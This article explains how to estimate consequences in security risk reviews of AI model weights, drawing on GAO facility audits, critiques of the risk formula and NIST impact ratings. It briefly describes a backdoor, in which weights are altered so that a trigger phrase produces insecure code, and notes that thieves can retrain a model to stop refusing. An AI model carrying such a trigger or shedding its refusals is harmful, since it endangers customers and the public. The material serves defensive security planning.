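# Estimating consequences in security risk reviews for AI model weights

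## What is a consequence in a security risk review?

A security risk review is a structured examination that an owner carries out to decide how much protection an asset, such as a building or a computer system, needs. The reviewer asks who might attack, how they could succeed, and how bad the result would be. Security professionals call the answer to the last question the consequence. For a government office, it is mostly deaths, injuries, damage and interrupted work. For an AI company's model weights, it is considerably harder to work out.

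### Model weights and who holds them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a design, called its architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The architecture determines which calculations the model performs and in what order. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights as the model processes an enormous body of text, and the final weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights, knows the architecture and has enough computing power can run the model.

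Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). Customers send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers without receiving the weights.

Even a closed model's weights have to exist in several places. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, considered five settings that need protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public API, and "on-premises" deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself, so a customer or partner may also hold a copy. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers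 to increasingly confine them to data centers.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The vocabulary of these reviews comes largely from building security. *Federal Facility Security* (2014), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of how federal agencies assess risks to their facilities, defines the three components of risk. A threat is an adversary's intention and capability to cause an undesirable event. A vulnerability is a weakness in design or operation that an adversary can exploit. A consequence is the level, duration and nature of the losses that result.

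The definition of consequence includes more than a single amount. A developer might lose the same revenue in the first week whether its chatbot goes down for a day or the chatbot's weights leak. Unlike the outage, however, the leak does not end, and it may also lead to other kinds of loss, such as attacks on third parties by people who downloaded the model.

A reviewer scores specific incidents, called undesirable events. The Interagency Security Committee's standard, the federal standard behind GAO's audit, listed 31 of them, including kidnapping, arson and a vehicle-borne explosive device. The standard describes a reasonable worst case for each. For example, a gunman could attack in many ways, and the standard describes the attack that intelligence suggests a federal building should be ready for. For model weights, "theft of the model" would be too vague to score. An insider copying the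 weights and a criminal group publishing them are separate undesirable events, and their consequences could be quite different even though the file is the same.

To combine the components, reviewers commonly use a simple formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the basic version that GAO describes, the reviewer rates threat, vulnerability and consequence from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and multiplies the ratings, so every event gets a score between 1 and 125. An invented example shows how much the consequence rating matters. A reviewer at an AI developer rates the copying of weights by an insider at 3 for threat, 4 for vulnerability and 5 for consequence, for a score of 60. A day-long outage of the same model gets 4, 4 and 2, for a score of 32, so insider copying gets priority in the security budget. If the reviewer had rated the consequence of insider copying at 2 and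 kept the other ratings the same, its score would have been 24 and the outage would have had priority.

Threat and vulnerability together represent the probability that the event happens. If a reviewer can estimate the actual probability and average loss, their product is the expected loss. For example, a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $5 million a year. Ratings from 1 to 5 only put events in a rough order, so a score of 60 does not mean twice the harm of a score of 30.

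The purpose of a security risk review is to choose protective measures. Under the federal standard, an agency should be able to use an assessment to determine whether its existing measures are sufficient and, if not, which further measures would reduce the risk most cheaply. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim for AI systems: safeguards proportionate to the risk at each phase of a system's life, and consistent decisions across cases. Safeguards can't be proportionate to the risk without some view of the consequence, and GAO warned that an agency that omits any of the three components may have too much or too little protection.

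### Compromise and misuse

A compromise is any loss of the secrecy, correctness or availability of the weights. (Information security specialists say confidentiality, integrity and availability.)

Secrecy fails when someone obtains a copy of the weights without permission. Theft gives one party a copy, while a leak makes copies available to anyone. The consequences differ because a spy agency has reasons to keep a stolen model to itself, but nobody controls who uses a leaked one. Correctness fails when someone alters the weights, perhaps so that the model writes insecure code when a certain phrase appears and otherwise behaves normally. Availability fails when the owner can no longer use the weights because an attacker has deleted them or encrypted them for ransom, and good backups limit this loss, though they don't help against theft.

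Most writing on the security of weights is about secrecy. RAND limited its 2024 study to theft, copying and mimicry, and treated integrity and availability as important but out of scope. Some more recent work is broader. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for facilities that run trained models, which is meant to protect the integrity of weights as well as their confidentiality. A reviewer who adopted the narrower scope would not score altered weights. That would be a significant gap, because the developer's customers would keep using the altered model and could be the first to be harmed.

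Misuse through an ordinary account is different because the weights stay where they are. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes such misuse of the company's Claude models by suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and ordinary criminals. One case was a network of fake dating apps for defrauding people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic detected these operations and shut them down between December 2025 and August 2026.

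A developer's safeguards are refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. Most of them work only while the developer runs the model, because requests then pass through its servers. The developer can't monitor or ban a thief who runs the model elsewhere, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing. The consequence of a theft is therefore the harm it makes possible beyond what a bad actor could already do through an account. What an attacker gains from a model, compared with having no model, is usually called uplift. A reviewer scoring theft needs to know how much of that uplift the safeguards were preventing.

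Distillation falls between theft and misuse. Someone sends a model a great many questions through its normal interface and trains another model on the answers. This copies some of the original's abilities without taking its weights. RAND counts distillation among the ways of stealing weights, in a group of attacks specific to AI, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese labs accused of copying its models. It seems best to score distillation as a separate undesirable event, because the attacker gets an imitation that may be much worse than the original.

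### Why weights are an unusual asset

Unlike someone who steals a vehicle, someone who copies model weights leaves the owner with a working original, so the owner may not notice. Police who find a stolen vehicle can return it, but the owner of copied weights cannot reverse the theft, because whoever holds the copy can easily make more. By 2024, RAND could already point to at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

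Although the model file cannot be recalled, legal tools such as takedown requests may still limit its large-scale use. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observes that a model's size and how much it is used affect how well these tools can work. Large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where there is a company to receive the request.

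Weights also contain the result of expensive training, ready to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Costs have grown since, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars in investment. The training cost is roughly what a thief saves, which is different from what the developer loses. The developer spent the money either way and still has the model, but it loses the advantage of being the only one to have it. That advantage could be worth much less than the training cost or much more.

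RAND notes that a thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. Running the model costs much less than training it. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model processes), or about 750 words of text. The architecture is a small amount of information that many employees need to know, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Neither requirement looks like much of a barrier to a capable attacker. But a thief with a data center may be able to do far more harm with the same weights than a thief with one server.

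*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the techniques that developers use to build models. A stolen training method is useful only to a party with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though such a party can then use it for several generations of models. A stolen weight file, by contrast, gives its holder a working capability at once, with no research of their own. A reviewer can therefore assume less about the thief's skill when estimating what happens soon after a theft of weights.

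The value of keeping a model's weights secret depends on what other people already have. RAND points out that once a developer has published the weights, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to a closed model that is only slightly better than current open-weight models. A reviewer is trying to estimate the marginal harm, which is the harm after a compromise minus the harm that would have happened anyway. This reasoning applies only to secrecy. A hospital that runs an open-weight model would still be at risk if someone altered its copy.

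### Who bears the loss

The developer bears part of the loss. TechTarget's *AI model theft*, a guide for businesses, lists damage to competitive standing, long-term revenue and reputation. It also mentions the sensitive data that an attacker might extract from a stolen model. Extracting it could harm the people and companies whose data was used in training. Customers may also be harmed if they depend on a model that becomes unavailable or act on the output of one that an attacker has altered.

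When someone uses the model to do harm, such as fraud or cyberattacks, the public bears the loss, including people who have never dealt with the developer. States have a stake in their military and economic advantage and in the security of the systems they run. RAND distinguishes the commercial motive for protecting weights, which has always existed, from the additional concern for national security and the wider public. ProtoThema reports that Anthropic, a developer, also described protecting the most powerful models as a matter of national security that requires cooperation between government and industry.

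AI developers have less incentive to count losses that fall on others. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks from their systems. A company's reviewer who counts only the company's own losses, as is normal in business, will therefore tend to underestimate the total. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to secure AI systems, which makes more sense if much of the loss would fall on the nation.

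### Security levels and attackers

RAND's 2024 study supplied the scales that most discussions of weight security now use. It groups attackers into five classes of operational capacity: OC1 is amateurs, OC2 is professionals making opportunistic attempts, OC3 is cybercrime syndicates and insiders, OC4 is the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and OC5 is the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Systems at security levels SL1 to SL4 can probably stop the matching class of attacker. The study describes SL5 more cautiously, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes it as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" OC5 operations. A Financial Times report of December 4, 2026, relayed in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, put both companies at or just below SL3.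 Many developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger protection.

### What a reviewer can and cannot see

According to GAO, an agency assessing a facility might get threat information from intelligence analyses, vulnerability information from site visits, and consequence information from interviews with tenants and facility managers. Interviews make sense for a building because the people who work there know how a fire or a month's closure would affect them.

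At an AI developer, a reviewer can still estimate the first two inputs by reading intelligence on which groups are trying to steal weights, counting the people with access, and hiring a team to attempt a break-in. Interviews will also identify the more immediate losses, such as which customers depend on the model and how long recovery from a deletion would take. But most of the consequences occur elsewhere and later, and some may never be traceable to the theft. Data center staff have no special knowledge of what a foreign agency would do with a copy eighteen months after taking it, or of how many people a criminal group could defraud with it in another country.

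Bengio and colleagues call a wider version of this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI systems quickly become more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to quantify the consequences of stealing any particular technique and left that judgment to the organisations concerned, whose reviewers still have to enter a rating for consequence.

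## What happens when a facility review leaves consequences out?

Several US agencies have reviewed federal buildings using methods that did not require reviewers to rate consequences. GAO auditors have followed these agencies for more than a decade. The buildings are mostly offices, hospitals, laboratories and border stations, but leaving out a component affects the risk calculation in the same way for a data center.

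### What the federal standard requires

The Interagency Security Committee (ISC) sets security rules for non-military federal buildings. The President created it in October 1995, six months after a truck bomb destroyed the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City, and it now has 66 member departments and agencies. Its main standard, *The Risk Management Process* (2024), is in its fourth version. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which chairs the committee, publishes the standard under the title *ISC Standard* but restricts three appendices to readers with a need to know, including the one with the full descriptions of the undesirable events. Agencies report their compliance for fiscal year 2025 using CISA's *Interagency Security Committee Compliance Policy and Compliance Benchmarks, 2024 Edition* (2024), which follows the 2024 version of the standard.

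A review starts with a facility security level from I to V. The building's tenants, advised by security staff, score the building from 1 to 4 on five equally weighted factors: mission criticality, symbolism, population, size and threat to the tenants. A total of 5 to 7 points means Level I, 8 to 12 means Level II, 13 to 17 means Level III and 18 to 20 means Level IV. The tenants may then move the level up or down by one to account for something the factors don't cover, such as damage that would spread to other infrastructure.

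Level V has no point total. An agency can choose it for a building that scores high on mission criticality or symbolism and is unique or nearly unique. The standard's example is a small research laboratory with little symbolic value that may be the only one in the country doing certain vital work on disease.

Some of the scoring factors already reflect consequences. Population matters because an attack on a crowded building could kill more people, and size matters partly because a large building costs more to repair. Any building with a child-care center automatically gets the highest population score. But the level describes the building as a whole. It determines a provisional package of protection, which planners use for a new lease or construction project. It also determines how often security staff must reassess the building, which is every five years for Levels I and II and every three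 years for the others.

The risk assessment then replaces the provisional package. The reviewer must assess the threat, vulnerability and consequence for every undesirable event on the committee's list. The committee also recommends adding events specific to a site, such as contamination at a biological laboratory. According to the standard, reviewers commonly measure consequence in human, economic, mission and psychological terms. The standard doesn't prescribe a formula, but an agency's method must be credible and defensible, and different professionals who apply it should get similar results.

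A review goes event by event because a building can have too much protection against one event and too little against another. In the standard's example, a building has a medium protection package, but its assessed risk is very high for theft and minimal for robbery. The package would leave some of the theft risk uncovered and waste money on protection against robbery.

The federal list grew from 31 events to 33 in 2016. GAO printed the new list in a 2017 audit, without the descriptions, which are sensitive. Most of the events are physical attacks such as arson, vehicle ramming and several kinds of bomb, but the list also includes theft, insider threat, unauthorized access, interruption of services and modification of services. The last three resemble the losses of secrecy, availability and correctness that a reviewer of model weights has to score, so the list is relevant to a data center.

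### Nine agencies in 2014

In its 2014 audit, GAO used agency documents and interviews with officials to compare nine agencies' methods with the standard. It checked whether each method considered all the undesirable events and assessed each component of risk for specific events.

| Agency | Facilities | Considers all events | Assesses threat | Assesses consequence | Assesses vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
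| Energy | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Justice | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State | 140 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 12 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Office of Personnel Management | 72 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Federal Protective Service | 9,600 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Veterans Affairs | 7,628 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
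| Interior | 34,914 | No | No | No | No |
| Total | 52,471 | | | | |

Six of the nine methods fell short in some way, and the three that met the standard covered only 156 buildings in total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Protective Service and the Department of the Interior did not assess consequences, and they held 44,526 of the 52,471 facilities, or about 85 percent. Most of those facilities belong to Interior, which didn't provide a count, so the auditors estimated one from a federal property database. GAO cautions that the findings for these nine agencies do not generalise to the rest of the committee's members.

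The auditors entered "no" in the table if an agency had no formal steps for analysing consequences, or if its ratings did not relate to specific events. An inspector at such an agency may well still have considered how many people a bomb could kill. But inspectors had no common way to do this, and later readers had no rating for that event to check.

Interior's officials attributed the gaps partly to the department's wide range of missions and partly to a lack of resources and expertise. In comments on a draft of the audit, Interior disputed the finding that its method did not meet the standard. It sent no further documents, and GAO kept the finding.

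The Federal Protective Service, which protects buildings that the government's property agency controls, spent about $35 million and four years on an assessment tool that it could not use. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2012) describes the interim replacement, which estimated vulnerability but not consequence. Officials said that consequence was not part of the original design and would have taken more time to validate. Three of the four risk experts whom the auditors consulted generally agreed that an agency cannot fully assess risk with such a tool. The service's director, David Patterson, told a House subcommittee that he was aware of the shortcoming, according to BieryGolick and Gomez in *GAO, FPS disagree over ability to assess federal building risk*. By 2016 the service had added an overall consequence score, which an algorithm calculates from information that the tool collects.

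The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's case concerned 12 of its own facilities, since the committee's standard does not apply to the nuclear plants the commission regulates or to the security of radioactive material. The commission held that a consequence analysis for each undesirable event was unnecessary, and GAO reports no further argument for that position.

### When the missing rating matters

An example with invented ratings shows what the commission's position would have to assume. Event A, perhaps vandalism, is rated 4 for threat, 4 for vulnerability and 1 for consequence. Event B, perhaps a vehicle bomb, is rated 2, 2 and 5.

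| Event | Threat × vulnerability | Threat × vulnerability × consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 |
| B | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 |

A reviewer who considers only threat and vulnerability ranks A first by a wide margin. Adding consequence puts B first. If B's consequence rating were 3, however, its score would be 12, and A would still rank first. Leaving out consequence changes the order only when the differences in consequence outweigh the differences in threat and vulnerability.

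The commission would be right to leave consequences out if every event at its offices had roughly the same consequence, or if it intended to buy the same protection however it ranked the risks. A consequence rating may do little to rank 12 offices against each other if they are similar buildings with similar staff. Within a single office, however, the committee's events range from vandalism to a vehicle bomb, and those losses are hard to treat as similar.

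The commission's vulnerability score could not substitute for an estimate of consequences. For each event, the commission calculated what percentage of the applicable protective measures a building already had. A building with 25 of the 50 measures against a gunman scored 50 percent. If it also had half of the measures against vandalism, and both events had the same threat rating, their scores would be identical. A manager with money to protect against only one of them would have no basis in the scores for choosing the gunman over vandalism.

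An unwritten judgment may be good enough for comparing events that differ greatly in severity. As the commission could point out, any manager knows a gunman is worse than a vandal. Such judgments are less reliable when nobody at the facility has experienced the loss, as would usually be the case with the theft of a model.

### One rating for every event

A method can also include a consequence rating that adds very little. The Justice Department's method, which the State Department adopted, gives each undesirable event a baseline rating for each of the three components. The baseline for consequence is the facility security level, so in a Level III building, every event from vandalism to a vehicle bomb starts with a consequence rating of 3. Assessors then adjust the ratings to reflect actual conditions, and Justice officials told GAO that assessors must document their reasons.

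Before any adjustment, event A in this building would score 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 and event B would score 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. A's score is still four times B's, as it was without a consequence rating, because both are multiplied by the same number. The starting rating is useful for comparing buildings, because the same event scores higher in a Level IV building than in a Level II building. Within one building, only the adjustments can make consequences change how events rank.

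The facility security level is also a questionable measure of consequence. One of its five factors is the threat to the tenants, and another, symbolism, partly reflects how attractive the building is as a target. An assessor who starts from the level and multiplies by threat counts some of the threat twice.

The Energy Department's method makes more use of the consequence rating. Its assessors first combine the threat and consequence ratings into a "significance rating" for each event, and they examine vulnerability more thoroughly when significance is high. They then multiply the threat, consequence and vulnerability ratings. The consequence rating therefore affects where the assessors spend their time as well as the final score.

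The committee's standard does not apply to a private AI developer's buildings, but a developer's reviewer could use its scoring. The following example uses an invented data center, scored by the criteria in the 2024 standard.

| Factor | The data center | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mission criticality | Holds information that could cause significant loss of life if compromised | 4 |
| Symbolism | No sign or public contact identifies it | 1 |
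| Population | 60 people | 1 |
| Size | 300,000 square feet | 4 |
| Threat to tenants | Little public contact, low crime, no history of protest or violence | 1 |
| Total | Level II | 11 |

The 4 for mission criticality assumes that the reviewer considers the weights very dangerous in the wrong hands. If the reviewer thought them harmless and gave a 1, the total would be 8 and the data center would still be Level II, so the most important judgment about the weights has no effect on the level.

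The standard offers ways around this. A reviewer could raise the level by one, or treat the data center like the unique research laboratory and choose Level V. But a developer that keeps the same weights in six data centers might decide that none of them is unique, even though a thief needs to steal from only one.

At Level II, the Justice Department's method would give an outage and the copying of the model the same starting consequence rating, 2. As in the earlier example of an AI developer, the outage would then rank first unless an assessor raised the rating for copying and wrote down why. The data center's manager would know far more about outages than about what a thief could do with the copy.

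A second data center with the same weights makes an outage at the first less serious, because it can take over some of the work, but it also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. A single rating for the whole facility cannot represent both effects.

### What later audits found

In the 2017 audit, GAO examined four other agencies and found that none of their methods fully met the standard. Customs and Border Protection and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used yes/no checklists for the perimeter, entrances and interior rooms, which covered vulnerability but not consequence. The Agricultural Research Service and the Forest Service considered all three components, but their department only began rating them and combining the ratings into a measure of risk shortly before the audit.

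FAA officials applied the committee's baseline threat to all their higher-level facilities because it standardised security across sites and because FAA policy held that the agency had no threat of its own above that baseline. They later concluded that this was no longer appropriate, partly because of a review conducted after a 2014 fire destroyed critical equipment in Chicago. A reviewer would not have learned from a checklist about doors and fences how much depended on that equipment.

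The audit also compared two decisions about X-ray machines. The FAA had recently required X-ray machines and metal detectors at all its higher-level facilities, at about $24,000 and $4,000 each. It controlled 55 such facilities that the government owned, so one of each per site would cost about $1.5 million. At a higher-level Forest Service building, the committee's baseline called for an X-ray machine, but a security specialist decided not to recommend one because the staff knew most of the people entering. Either decision might have been correct, but neither agency had documented its decision or based it on a risk assessment, so a later manager could not have checked the reasoning.

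The agencies have since improved their written policies, slowly in some cases. By 2016 the committee had certified five agencies' assessment tools and started a training program, and GAO had closed both of its 2014 recommendations as implemented. Customs and Border Protection issued a handbook in January 2020 that requires all three components. GAO reports that the FAA updated its policy in September 2023, almost six years after the audit, and that FAA staff must now evaluate how each undesirable event would affect the agency's mission.

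It is less clear how far practice has changed. Marroni (2023) told the Senate in *Federal Facilities* that the committee had used a self-assessment questionnaire to measure agencies' compliance since 2019. It began verifying the answers only in fiscal year 2023, starting with 10 departments and agencies. Committee officials said that agencies' policies generally matched the standard but that individual buildings met it less often.

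Marroni also reported that Federal Protective Service assessments produced more than 32,000 security recommendations from fiscal year 2017 through 2023. Tenants did not respond to more than half of them and carried out fewer than 1,800. Some tenants told auditors that 45 days was too little time to decide, and cost and feasibility also counted against many measures. Better consequence ratings might make some recommendations more persuasive, but they can't help with the ones that tenants never answer.

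In the latest case, GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had still not fully implemented the standard. Undercover investigators carried a prohibited weapon into 30 of its medical facilities, and staff never detected it. In June 2026 the department produced a plan with milestone dates. That month, GAO's *VA Medical Facility Security* (2026) noted that the department had not fully acted on recommendations from 2018 about its risk assessment method. This is evidence of slow compliance more than of a problem with rating consequences, which the department was already doing in 2014. The gaps GAO cited as examples in 2026 were in documenting decisions and measuring performance.

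None of these audits shows that leaving out consequences made a building less safe. The auditors checked methods against a standard but did not compare losses between buildings where reviewers rated consequences and buildings where they didn't. Their warning that agencies may put security money in the wrong places is an inference, though the ranking example suggests it is sound.

### When the three components are not independent

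The examples so far assume that multiplying all three components gives a sensible ranking. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that methods based on the formula can fail to direct resources to where they would reduce risk most. The paper begins with examples from RAMCAP, a framework the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used for protecting critical assets, then turns to more fundamental problems. One is that the formula leaves out correlations among the components, which can reverse the ranking.

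Suppose a data center will hold one of two models next year, each equally likely. If it holds the ordinary model, there is a 2 percent chance that someone will try to steal the weights, and a theft would cost $20 million. If it holds the advanced model, there is an 18 percent chance of an attempt, and a theft would cost $180 million. Half of all attempts succeed in either case.

The average chance of an attempt is 10 percent and the average loss is $100 million. A reviewer who multiplies the averages gets:

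0.10 × 0.5 × $100 million = $5 million a year

Working through the two cases separately gives a different answer:

Ordinary model: 0.02 × 0.5 × $20 million = $0.2 million

Advanced model: 0.18 × 0.5 × $180 million = $16.2 million

Average of the two: $8.2 million a year

The first calculation is too low because attempts are most likely exactly when a theft would be most costly. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

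average of (T × C) = average T × average C + covariance of T and C

Here T is the chance of an attempt and C is the loss. Their covariance is $6.4 million. Half of all attempts succeed, so the reviewer's figure is $3.2 million too low.

An error of this size can change which risk ranks higher. Suppose the developer also faces a risk of sabotage, with a 12 percent chance of an attempt each year, a 50 percent chance of success and a loss of $100 million whichever model is at the facility. The expected loss from sabotage is $6 million a year. Multiplying averages gives $5 million for theft, which ranks it below sabotage, but the correct figure is $8.2 million, which ranks it above.

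Multiplying averages can also overstate the risk. Owners tend to guard their most valuable assets best, so vulnerability may be low where consequence is high. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 10 percent for both models, but an attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time against the ordinary model and 20 percent of the time against the advanced one. Multiplying averages still gives $5 million a year, but the correct figure is $2.6 million.

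A reviewer can avoid much of this problem by scoring the theft of each model as a separate undesirable event, because the formula is accurate within each case. This is a good reason to use the committee's event-by-event approach, and to avoid an average figure for "a model" when a developer's models differ greatly in ability.

### Attackers who adapt

Splitting events does not account for the fact that an attacker can change plans in response to the defender. A thief, unlike a storm, may move to the less protected building. Suppose a developer keeps the same weights at two sites and expects one attempt to steal them this year, with an 80 percent chance that it will be at the first site and a 20 percent chance that it will be at the second. At either site, the attempt would have an 80 percent chance of success, and a successful theft would cause $500 million in losses. The developer can afford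 either a major upgrade at the first site, which would cut the chance of success there to 20 percent, or smaller upgrades at both sites, which would cut it to 40 percent at each.

| Choice | Expected loss if the attacker's plans stay the same | Expected loss if the attacker picks the weaker site |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | $400 million | $400 million |
| Major upgrade at the first site | $160 million | $400 million |
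| Smaller upgrades at both sites | $200 million | $200 million |

The threat to each site depends partly on the developer's decision. If an attacker learns of the major upgrade, they will go to the second site, and the developer will have spent the money for nothing. A calculation that uses fixed threat estimates misses this, so it wrongly ranks the major upgrade as the best option.

Cox and colleagues favoured two-level models for this reason. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes their description of a defender who predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly. The last column of the table is a very simple version of this. It assumes an attacker who knows about the upgrade and can reach either site, which is plausible for a state agency with a source inside the company but much less so for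 an opportunistic thief.

To predict a response, the defender also needs to know what the attacker wants, which may not be the greatest possible damage. Vicki Bier, a professor who advised a National Research Council panel on DHS's methods, told the Center for Public Integrity that the department's threat assessments tended to assume that attackers want to maximise deaths or property damage. She thought some might be content with an attack that got a lot of media coverage.

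An attacker's gain from stealing model weights could differ widely from the defender's loss. An extortionist may want the theft to be public, while a spy agency would rather keep it secret. A reviewer who estimates consequences only from the developer's side could therefore also misjudge the threat. Leaving consequences out makes the threat even harder to estimate, because attackers choose their targets partly for what an attack would achieve.

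### What defenders of the formula reply

The panel that Bier advised wrote the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which recommended that DHS use the framework Risk = f(T,V,C), while "fully appreciating the complexity involved with each term in the case of terrorism." The notation means that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, without specifying how to combine them. Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010) says the review found the conceptual framework generally appropriate but its use frequently deficient. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the review called DHS's formula for terrorism risk, which multiplied the three terms, "seriously deficient" and the estimates that went into it "crude, simplistic, and misleading."

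These accounts are compatible if one separates the use of the three components from the decision to multiply them. The review supports keeping the components but criticises how DHS estimated and combined them. This distinction is also the best defence of the ISC standard. The standard describes risk as a function of the three components and notes that various mathematical models are available, but it does not mandate any of them, so an agency that multiplies ratings from 1 to 5 has chosen to do so.

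The review also found DHS's analysis of natural disasters mature, Security Today reports. Floods and earthquakes leave records of how often they happen and how much damage they do, and they don't react to defences. The same is true of many data center outages. A reviewer can estimate the chance of a power failure from maintenance records and, with reasonable confidence, multiply it by the cost of a day's interruption. The same multiplication is much less reliable for theft, even if the reviewer rates both events on the same form and scale.

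Some defenders of the formula have argued that critics rely on toy examples and have not shown that the alternatives would work for a real analysis of terrorism. The complaint about toy examples is a weak defence of the formula's accuracy, because one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim that it ranks risks correctly. The practical objection is stronger. A two-level model requires estimates of what the attacker knows, wants and can do after each possible defence, and an analyst who guesses at these could produce a more elaborate calculation that is no more accurate.

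Some methods fall between the two. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, proposed a quantitative framework for individual assets. The analyst first searches broadly for plausible attack scenarios, then assesses consequence, vulnerability and the likelihood of each threat, in that order, and finally compares the benefits and costs of protective measures. Because the consequence estimate comes first, the threat estimate can account for how attractive each outcome would be to an attacker.

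Critics and supporters of the formula both need an estimate of consequence. The estimate matters even more in a two-level model, because the defender uses it to compare the outcomes of every move and response. The choice between the methods probably depends on how many assets need protection. Interior had about 35,000 buildings and reported a shortage of expertise, so it may only have been able to manage simple ratings. An AI developer with a few sites and a few valuable models could work through the likely responses of its most capable attackers one by one.

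## How do information security standards score impact?

US government information security standards rate impact as low, moderate or high, based on how bad it would be to lose the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information. Facility reviewers instead rate events, such as arson at a particular building. Federal agencies may not waive the impact rating, so the gap that GAO found in facility reviews is less likely here. But a three-level rating conveys very little about a loss as large and uncertain as the theft of a leading AI model.

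### Low, moderate and high

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes most of these standards. The basic scale comes from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. It covers unclassified federal information and federal systems other than national security systems. Private companies that run critical infrastructure may choose to use it.

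The reviewer gives each type of information three ratings. A loss of confidentiality is unauthorised disclosure. A loss of integrity is unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is a disruption of access or use. An attacker who deletes model weights therefore causes a loss of integrity as well as a loss of availability. For each kind of loss, the reviewer chooses a rating by the adverse effect that could be expected to follow:

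| Rating | Adverse effect | The organisation's work | Assets and money | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Continues, noticeably less effectively | Minor damage or loss | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | Continues, significantly less effectively | Significant damage or loss | Significant harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | At least one primary function stops | Major damage or loss | Severe harm, including deaths or life-threatening injuries |

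A moderate rating for confidentiality means that disclosure could have a serious adverse effect, and a high rating for availability means that a disruption could have a severe or catastrophic one. Any one of the effects in a table row is enough for that row's rating, so a leak that costs the organisation almost nothing still rates high if it could lead to someone's death.

NIST attaches no dollar figures to "minor", "significant" and "major". A loss of $50 million might be major for a start-up and minor for a company that spends billions on training. The boundary at loss of life is much clearer, and the confidentiality rating for the most capable models will often depend on it.

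"Not applicable" is also an allowed rating, but only for confidentiality. In one of NIST's examples, public information on a web server is rated "not applicable" for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. The same approach suits an open-weight model, whose weights are already public.

Most systems hold several types of information. For each of the three objectives, the system takes the highest rating among them, which NIST calls the high water mark. For example, a power plant's control system holds sensor data, rated high for integrity and availability, and routine administrative information, rated low for all three objectives. The system therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because disclosure of system-level information could do more damage than a low rating allows for.

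NIST also requires system information, such as password files and cryptographic keys, to be as well protected as the most sensitive user information on the system. At an AI developer, the keys that decrypt the weights would need as much protection as the weights.

### From ratings to controls

A companion standard, FIPS 200, applies the high water mark a second time, across the three objectives:

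System impact level = highest of (confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A system's impact level is the highest of its three ratings, so a system is low-impact only if all three are low. The level is used to select one of three baselines, according to *Selecting Security Control Baselines*, part of NIST's catalogue of controls. A control is a specific protective measure, and a baseline is a starting set of controls. The low baseline has 149 controls and the high baseline has about 370, according to SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Data Classification* (2026), a vendor's guide. Each higher baseline includes the one below it.

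The second high water mark is simple but discards information, because a system rated high only for availability gets the same baseline as one rated high for everything.

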